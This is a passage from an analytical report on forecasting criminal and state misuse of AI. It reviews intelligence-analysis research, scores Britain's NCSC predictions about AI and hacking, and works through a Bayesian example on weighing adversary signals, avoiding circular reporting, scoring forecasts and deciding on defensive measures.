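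Mandel, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami and their colleagues ran controlled tests of Heuer's method, published in 2018 and 2019. They asked intelligence analysts to judge the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictitious tribes, a problem with a calculable answer. Some analysts had recently learned the method and used it, while others worked however they liked.

In the 2018 paper, the analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In the 2019 paper, which covers 50 analysts, those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The method may have made judgements less consistent, and the evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed.

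Simple statistics helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged several analysts' answers. This cut the average error by 61%.

The tribe problem came with all the hypotheses and reliable data about each one, which analysts never have in real intelligence work. So the tests could not show whether the method helps analysts think of an explanation they would have missed. A forecaster could reasonably use a matrix to list explanations for a rise in AI job advertisements, then ask several people to estimate the probability of each explanation separately and average their estimates.

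### Preparations, capabilities and personal impressions

Analysts have long argued over whether to judge adversaries by what they could do or by what they intend to do. Cynthia Grabo, who spent most of her career working on attack warning for the US government, wrote a manual on the subject in the early 1970s, later published as *Anticipating Surprise*. She rejected the common advice to report only an enemy's capabilities, not its intentions, because leaders need to know whether an attack is coming. But she wanted analysts to infer intentions largely from preparations, especially expensive and unusual ones that make little sense in peacetime.

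One of Grabo's examples is the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. In the preceding weeks the Soviet Union called up reservists, took trucks from the civilian economy and moved large forces to the border while its leaders negotiated with the Czechoslovak government. An analyst who trusted the preparations over the talks would have been right about the danger. The preparations were less informative about the date, and Grabo warned against expecting to predict when an attack will come, since leaders can postpone one that is ready.

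Yarhi-Milo's archival study found that intelligence organisations relied heavily on an adversary's military capabilities, which they have the staff and the duty to count, whereas leaders favoured vivid personal impressions.

| Case | What intelligence organisations emphasised | What impressed the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Nazi Germany in the 1930s | German rearmament | Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler in 1938 |
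| The United States under Carter | Growth of Soviet forces | The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and Soviet explanations that Carter considered lies |
| The United States under Reagan | Soviet forces that remained powerful | Reagan's summit meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev from 1985 |

Chamberlain came home from his first meeting believing that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan came to trust Gorbachev while much of American intelligence remained wary. Carter's advisers also disagreed with each other about Soviet activity in Africa. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, saw a hostile plan, while Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, was more inclined to see opportunism.

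These cases show which evidence people paid attention to, but not which kind predicts better. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrously wrong, while Reagan's of Gorbachev was broadly right. Counting weapons could mislead too, since British intelligence exaggerated German air power in 1938. Yarhi-Milo also studied governments facing a single powerful rival, and a police unit that follows dozens of small gangs may work differently.

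Grabo's approach implies that a forecaster should give little weight to a speech about AI and much more to signs that a group is paying developers, acquiring equipment or running trials. This works well for the People's Liberation Army, whose procurement leaves records, but less well for criminals, because a gang can prepare to use AI by opening an account, which leaves no comparable visible evidence. Once nearly every group has access to a capable model, access also no longer helps a forecaster tell which groups will use it for attacks. Evidence of intent then matters more, including private statements about which targets a group wants to attack and what risks it will accept.

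Yarhi-Milo's findings are a reason for caution about how people weigh the evidence. A security agency, for example, may give too much weight to test scores and purchases because it can count them. To reduce the influence of vivid impressions, one person could summarise each signal in plain text, without screenshots or famous names, before another estimates its likelihood ratio.

### Two British assessments of AI and hacking

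Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two sets of time-bound predictions about AI and hacking. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* appeared in January 2024 and covered the next two years, though several of its predictions ran only to 2025. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025.

Both use the British government's probability scale, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%. The table compares the main predictions with public evidence up to December 2026, most of it from the sequence of attacks described earlier.

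| Made in | Prediction | NCSC's wording | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI increases the number and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Many attackers worked faster with AI, but nobody has isolated its effect on totals | Probably right |
| 2024 | More advanced uses arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | The earliest case in the sequence dates from June 2025 | Right, on public evidence |
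| 2024 | Only actors with good training data, expertise and resources make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | A state group ran the main case of 2025, but one person with chatbots was attacking Mexican government networks by December | Mostly right on who, wrong on why |
| 2024 | Capable groups sell AI tools to anyone who will pay | Almost certain, with no clear deadline | Sellers advertised many tools, few of them proven | Too vague to score |
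| 2025 | AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain | Attackers built a system that turned software fixes into attacks | Right |
| 2025 | The most significant development is AI help with finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | Google found a zero-day tool that it believes criminals developed with AI | Right so far |
| 2025 | AI improves existing methods and does not create new kinds of threat | Highly likely | Most documented attacks used familiar techniques | Right so far |
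| 2025 | Only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term | No probability given | A criminal used AI agents to build and run a mass login theft in under six hours | Probably too narrow |
| 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks occur by 2027 | Unlikely | Google reported an intrusion in November 2026 with no human involvement at any stage | Wrong, if the attack was "advanced" |
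| 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No public measure exists | Cannot be scored |

The NCSC was generally right about how AI would help attackers, but too cautious about how soon AI could work without supervision and how widely advanced uses would spread. Several of its correct predictions were also easy to make, because criminals were already using AI for phishing and coding by January 2024.

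The prediction about automated attacks is the most interesting failure. An event with a 25% to 35% probability should happen about three times in ten, so one occurrence does not show that the estimate was poor. But NCSC also wrote, without hedging, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". The November intrusion contradicts that unless a person who sets up a system and leaves counts as being in the loop. NCSC did not define "advanced" either, and the attack relied on flaws that software makers had already fixed. The deadline, "to 2027", could mean the start or the end of that year.

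The reasoning behind the 2024 assessment became outdated sooner than its conclusions did. NCSC expected attackers to need good data to train their own AI for sophisticated work, but the actors in the best-known cases of 2025 used commercial models. By May 2025, NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt existing models. It said the new assessment built on the earlier one, but did not explain which judgements had changed. Under ICD 203, American analysts are supposed to explain such changes, and British forecasters would benefit from adopting the same rule.

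NCSC did qualify its predictions. Its 2024 assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and its 2025 assessment warned that "technical surprise is likely". These warnings are sensible, but readers can't tell from them which predictions a surprise would change, or by how much.

The assessments disclose almost nothing about adversaries' own statements. According to both, NCSC combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. The 2024 assessment rates the intent of states and organised criminals as "high" and that of less skilled hackers as "opportunistic", but it gives no evidence for these ratings. Neither document quotes an adversary or mentions forum posts, job advertisements or procurement notices. NCSC may have used all of these and kept them out of the public versions to protect its sources. Outsiders therefore can't tell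 from the public versions whether adversaries' expectations made the predictions better or worse.

Later NCSC statements also only weakly confirm the January prediction. NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* says criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, which closely matches that prediction. An NCSC announcement of its chief's first major speech makes the same claim and then refers to the January assessment. NCSC may have had new evidence by then, but the assessment, the review and the announcement are probably not independent sources.

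### Why a good average record may not carry over

Intelligence forecasts can be accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, assessed 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give much higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who always gives the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all, so it is impressive that these forecasts did well on both.

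Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and everybody did better on easier questions. The main fault was underconfidence. Analysts tended to choose probabilities too close to 50%, and the researchers improved the forecasts by moving them towards 0% or 100%.

Yirka (2014) reports in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that the forecasts came from two teams that covered the Middle East and Africa. Mandel gives examples in Policy Options. In one, analysts saw a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. In another, they considered it almost certain that distrust between a country and an armed group would prevent a closer alliance.

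Analysts can use decades of history to answer such questions, and predicting that things will stay much the same is often correct. But AI misuse has a short history, and the tools change within the period of a typical forecast. A base rate for autonomous attacks taken from 2024 would have been close to zero and a poor guide to late 2026. Analysts have also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because few AI predictions with clear deadlines have come due.

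AI forecasts are also more likely to fail together. Suppose a team makes ten forecasts, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the forecasts concern unrelated countries, the team will usually get about nine right. If they all depend entirely on models improving slowly, the team has a 90% chance of getting all ten right and a 10% chance of getting all ten wrong, though the expected accuracy is 90% in both cases.

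The correction that helped the Canadian analysts could make forecasts of AI misuse less accurate. Lowering a 30% forecast of automated attacks to 15% would make sense for a team with a long record of underconfidence on similar questions. Without such a record, the same adjustment would have made NCSC's prediction worse. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests that intelligence services apply to their work: whether it met professional standards, was accurate and influenced a decision. None is perfect. An assessment of AI can pass the first test by following every rule in ICD 203 and still rely on an outdated view of what the models can do.

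## Combining the signals into a dated forecast

A forecaster who has weighed each signal separately still has to turn them into one probability with a date attached. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Define the event, the class of actor and the deadline.
2. Set a base rate.
3. Choose a few indicators, and decide in advance what counts as seeing one.
4. Estimate a likelihood ratio for each indicator from past hits and false alarms.
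5. Find out which signals share an origin, and count those once.
6. Spread the probability over dates.
7. Combine the result with tests of what AI can do.
8. Score the forecast after the deadline.

The forecaster should finish the first four steps before looking at any new evidence, because it is easy to adjust a definition or threshold to suit a signal that has already appeared.

### Defining the event

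The example forecast is whether, during 2027, criminals without state backing will use an AI system to break into at least ten organisations, with the system finding a zero-day and exploiting it without a person directing it. Two cases from 2026 came close. In one, Google believes it may have stopped criminals from using a zero-day tool developed with AI. In the other, which Google described in November, an unattended system attacked flaws that already had fixes.

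Most of the effort in writing a forecast question goes into the rules for borderline cases. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a good model. The question covered critical infrastructure in 19 named countries up to 1 July 2026. It listed who could attribute an attack to a state, and excluded blocked attacks, pure espionage and attacks by criminals. Its weakness was that an attack counted as AI-enabled if credible reports called it "AI-powered" or something similar, so a marketing label could have decided the answer.

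The 2027 question therefore needs a stricter rule. Two organisations that investigated separately must each describe what the AI did. Their reports can appear until the end of March 2028, because investigators often publish months after an attack.

### Setting a base rate and choosing indicators

Attackers have used AI agents in real break-ins since at least September 2025, and in the little over a year since then there has been no public case of this event. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for things that have not happened yet, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year after *n* years without one, which is a third when *n* = 1. Suppose the forecaster thinks only 30% of such campaigns would involve criminals without state backing, reach ten organisations and get two confirmations in time. The base rate is then a third of 30%, or 10%.

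This figure is sensitive to the unit of time used. Applying Laplace's rule to months instead of years gives 48% rather than a third, which would raise the base rate to about 14%. Broader cybercrime statistics are not much more reliable. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* that estimates of the total damage vary widely. Forecasters in Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* gave wide ranges for a period of only months because they had limited data on past attacks.

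The main indicator in the example is evidence that a criminal group with a proven record is paying developers to build such a system. A leaked payroll or a worker's account counts as evidence, but an advertisement does not. Suppose the forecaster estimates the indicator's likelihood ratio from 50 earlier occasions when criminals might have adopted a new technique within a year. They adopted it on five of those occasions, and evidence of hiring came first in three of the five. Evidence of hiring also appeared in nine of the 45 cases where they did not adopt it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60% (three of five) divided by 20% (nine of 45), or 3.

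With only five successes, one more case would raise the ratio to 4, and one fewer would lower it to 2. If the forecaster had failed to record nine false alarms, the true ratio would be 1.5. Nobody has published a record like this for AI hiring, so a forecaster today would have to guess the ratio and should give a range.

### Four reports from one source

Suppose that in late December 2026, four reports say criminals are paying people to build such a system, and each report has a ratio of 3. How far the reports should move the forecast depends on their sources.

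| What lies behind the four reports | Combined ratio | Forecast, from a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated groups, seen by different observers | 81 | 90% |
| Two unrelated groups, each reported twice | 9 | 50% |
| One group, reported four times | 3 | 25% |
| Either the first or the third, with equal probability | 3.6 | 29% |

The last row, where the forecaster can't tell whether the reports are independent, is the least intuitive. Even a moderate suspicion of circular reporting should keep the forecast close to the 25% for a single report, rather than about halfway between 25% and 90%. If the event were not coming, four separate observers would all see hiring by chance only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴), whereas one false alarm repeated four times would appear 20% of the time. Copying is therefore by far the likelier explanation for four matching reports when the event is not coming.

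Reports about four real groups can also share an origin, such as a new model or an alarming news story that all four are reacting to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes modelling AI risk with Bayesian networks, which suit this problem well. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. A forecaster can draw all four reports as results of one observation, so that the calculation counts that observation only once.

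In the example, the forecaster finds that all four reports go back to one leaked chat, so the forecast is 25%.

### Spreading the forecast over the year

Hiring comes before use, but the interval between them is uncertain. Suppose that the hiring in the leaked chat began at the end of December, and that when hiring leads to use, the intervals are distributed as in the second column of the table below. For simplicity, suppose also that only this group could cause the event.

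| When use begins | Share of cases in which hiring leads to use | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| April to June | 25% | 8% |
| July to September | 25% | 8% |
| October to December | 20% | 6% |
| After 2027 | 20% | 6% |
| Never | | 69% |

Since 80% of the intervals end within the year, a 25% forecast for 2027 implies a 31% chance (0.25/0.8) that use will follow at some point. The forecaster then divides that 31% among the periods. Someone who ignored the last two rows would take the hiring to mean that the event was certain to happen in 2027.

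The table also shows how the forecast should fall if nothing happens. If the forecaster knows at the end of June that the event has not occurred, the chance of it occurring by December is 14% divided by the remaining 89%, or about 16%. But if investigators need three months to publish their findings, as they may, the forecaster knows only that nothing happened before April, and the forecast should fall only to about 23%.

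The intervals are the least certain part of the calculation. The best public comparison is HexStrike, where real use came at most a little over seven months after a state group's trials, and may have been by a different group.

### Adding tests of AI capability

The base rate of 10% covers both the case where criminals can get a model able to do the whole task and the case where they can't. Suppose the forecaster gives each case a 50% chance, and puts the probability of the event at 18% in the first and 2% in the second. The average is still 10%.

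Now suppose a downloadable model passes a test of the whole task early in January. The forecaster should start from 18% instead of 10%, and the hiring evidence raises the forecast to about 40%. If the forecaster learned instead that no such model would be available that year, the same evidence would raise the forecast to only about 6%. A test of a model that its developer has withheld is weak evidence of what criminals can get.

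The ratio may not stay at 3 after the test, because groups that will never succeed also start hiring once everyone knows that a capable model exists. If that doubles the false alarm rate from 20% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the forecast is 25% rather than 40%.

A model that fails a test may still be able to do more than its score indicates. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* warns that AI's hacking abilities are evolving faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

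### Scoring forecasts with and without the signals

The Brier score measures how far a set of forecasts was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

To find out whether adversary signals improve forecasts, a forecaster has to record two probabilities for every question, one with the signals and one without. Suppose 50 new questions turn out like the 50 past occasions, with five events, hiring reports before three of them, and nine false alarms. Hiring reports are absent in 40% of the cases with an event and 80% of the cases without one, a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so when no report appears the forecast falls from 10% to about 5%.

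| Method | Forecast when hiring is reported | Forecast when it is not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signals | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Count each signal once | 25% | 5% | 0.083 |
| Treat four copies of each report as independent | 90% | 5% | 0.184 |

The signals improve the score by about 8% when used properly, but careless use makes it twice as bad as it would be without them. Because the signals are so weak, the gain is small, and sloppy counting can easily cancel it.

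The table also shows that a forecaster can get a low Brier score without skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The forecaster who ignores every signal gets close to that by repeating the base rate, because most of the events don't happen. Brier scores can be compared only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

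It is almost impossible to judge a forecaster's skill from a single question about a rare event. The RAND question ended with a forecast of 4% and no qualifying attack, which scores 0.0016. An earlier question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), drew a forecast of about 1% and also resolved "no". Someone who said 0% would have beaten both forecasts. If the true chance was 4% each time, it would take roughly 400 such questions to separate a forecaster who said 4% from one who said 0%. Forecasters will learn faster from questions about smaller, more frequent events, such as whether a certain type of attack appears in the next quarterly report.

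### What existing forecasts use instead

Published forecasts of AI misuse already follow several of these steps, but they mostly use AI's test scores as the indicator. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

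The study asked how the risk would change with different AI abilities and safeguards. It could also have asked about changes in adversaries, such as how much the risk would rise if a violent group recruited trained biologists.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closer, because one of its model's six parameters is the share of capable people who would try to make a virus in a given year. Righetti puts this share at about 0.3 per million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 0.03 per million for those with a bachelor's degree in science or technology. If AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, the share for bachelor's graduates would double, and many more graduates would be capable of making a virus. The annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and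 five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

These estimates of willingness are based on historical cases, comparisons with other rare events and expert judgement. Adversary signals could improve them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that motivated people rarely have the expertise, so evidence that a motivated group was gaining it would be especially informative.

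*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses threat intelligence to estimate how much harm nine kinds of cyberattack would cause without AI. It then raises those estimates according to how well AI does on two hacking benchmarks, so a rise in criminal hiring would change them only if someone revised the baseline. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), defines its indicators broadly enough to include other evidence. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and how often each one attacks, which criminals' own records could help estimate.

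A critic quoted in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that multiplying such figures is useful, because the number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable. Criminals' accounts of their costs and earnings would help forecasters estimate that level of profit.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also separates attackers' willingness from their capability. In its small pilot survey, respondents estimated the probability that a worm (malware that spreads by itself) would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled under the assumption that AI widely gave moderately skilled attackers the necessary exploits. GovAI published the report in July 2026, so the forecasts for that year can soon be scored.

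In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts expected American losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. These forecasts were again conditional on AI progress, with no separate estimate for what criminals were preparing.

AI models now produce some of these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) takes the median of four models' estimates for risks including cyberattacks and epidemics. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web for its own evidence, so it may well find reports about adversaries. But all four could find the same article, and their agreement would then be another case of circular reporting.

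AI forecasters could make adversary signals much less work to test. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, although their skill at conditional ones is still uncertain. A researcher could have one system answer hundreds of questions twice, once with a file of adversary signals and once without. In the second run, the system's search tool would have to exclude those signals.

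AI companies have more private evidence than anyone else because they can see misused accounts. Yet *Toward Quantitative Modeling* describes their typical risk framework as a set of rules in which a test result triggers safeguards. Reports on misused accounts could supply the missing estimates of how many people try to cause harm and where they fail. They could also show that the threshold for safeguards was too high, if attackers were already getting real help from a model that had passed its tests.

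### Whether past scepticism still counts

AI may progress faster than adversaries expect, which is a serious objection to relying on their expectations. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

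Todd made the same mistake, predicting that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The forecast was too low partly because Todd was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, and so chose figures halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Even people who expected fast AI progress underestimated AI's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The median forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 62% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 82%, up from 35% a year earlier. Criminals may well make the same error, so their doubts about future models deserve little weight.

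Adversaries still know their own bottlenecks, such as how many victims a ransomware crew can negotiate with at once. Todd's review offers some support for keeping ability and effect separate, because most forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by then. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, so use can spread faster than expected. A bottleneck can also disappear if AI becomes able to do that work.

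In the example, a forecaster should therefore apply Todd's finding to the part of the forecast about models. If the chance that criminals can get a capable model rises from 50% to 70%, the base rate rises from 10% to about 13%, and the forecast with the hiring evidence rises from 25% to about 31%. The probabilities of 18% and 2% should change only if there is new evidence about criminals.

### When a signal should change a decision

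A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The table shows three measures that a group of companies could take. Each measure would prevent $10 million of losses if the event happened.

| Measure | Cost | Worth taking above | At 10%, without the signal | At 25%, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install software fixes faster | $0.2 million | 2% | Yes | Yes |
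| Pay for extra monitoring | $1.5 million | 15% | No | Yes |
| Take exposed systems offline | $5 million | 50% | No | No |

The hiring evidence changes only the decision about monitoring. The companies should install fixes faster regardless of what criminals are doing, and the evidence is too weak to justify taking systems offline. A forecaster who had counted four copies as independent reports would also have recommended taking systems offline.

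A signal can be useful even when false alarms are common. Over the 50 questions in the scoring example, companies that paid for monitoring after each of the 12 hiring reports would spend $18 million and prevent $30 million of losses, even though nine of the alarms were false. Paying for monitoring on all 50 questions would cost $75 million and prevent $50 million of losses. The hiring reports would still miss two of the five events, so companies should not wait for a report before adopting cheap protection.

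Timing matters as well as cost. If monitoring takes six months to set up, it will come too late for about a third of the uses that follow hiring. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises governments to create a framework for such decisions even though the timing of AI-enabled attacks is unknown. A forecaster and a decision-maker can do this on a small scale by agreeing in advance which probability will trigger which measure.
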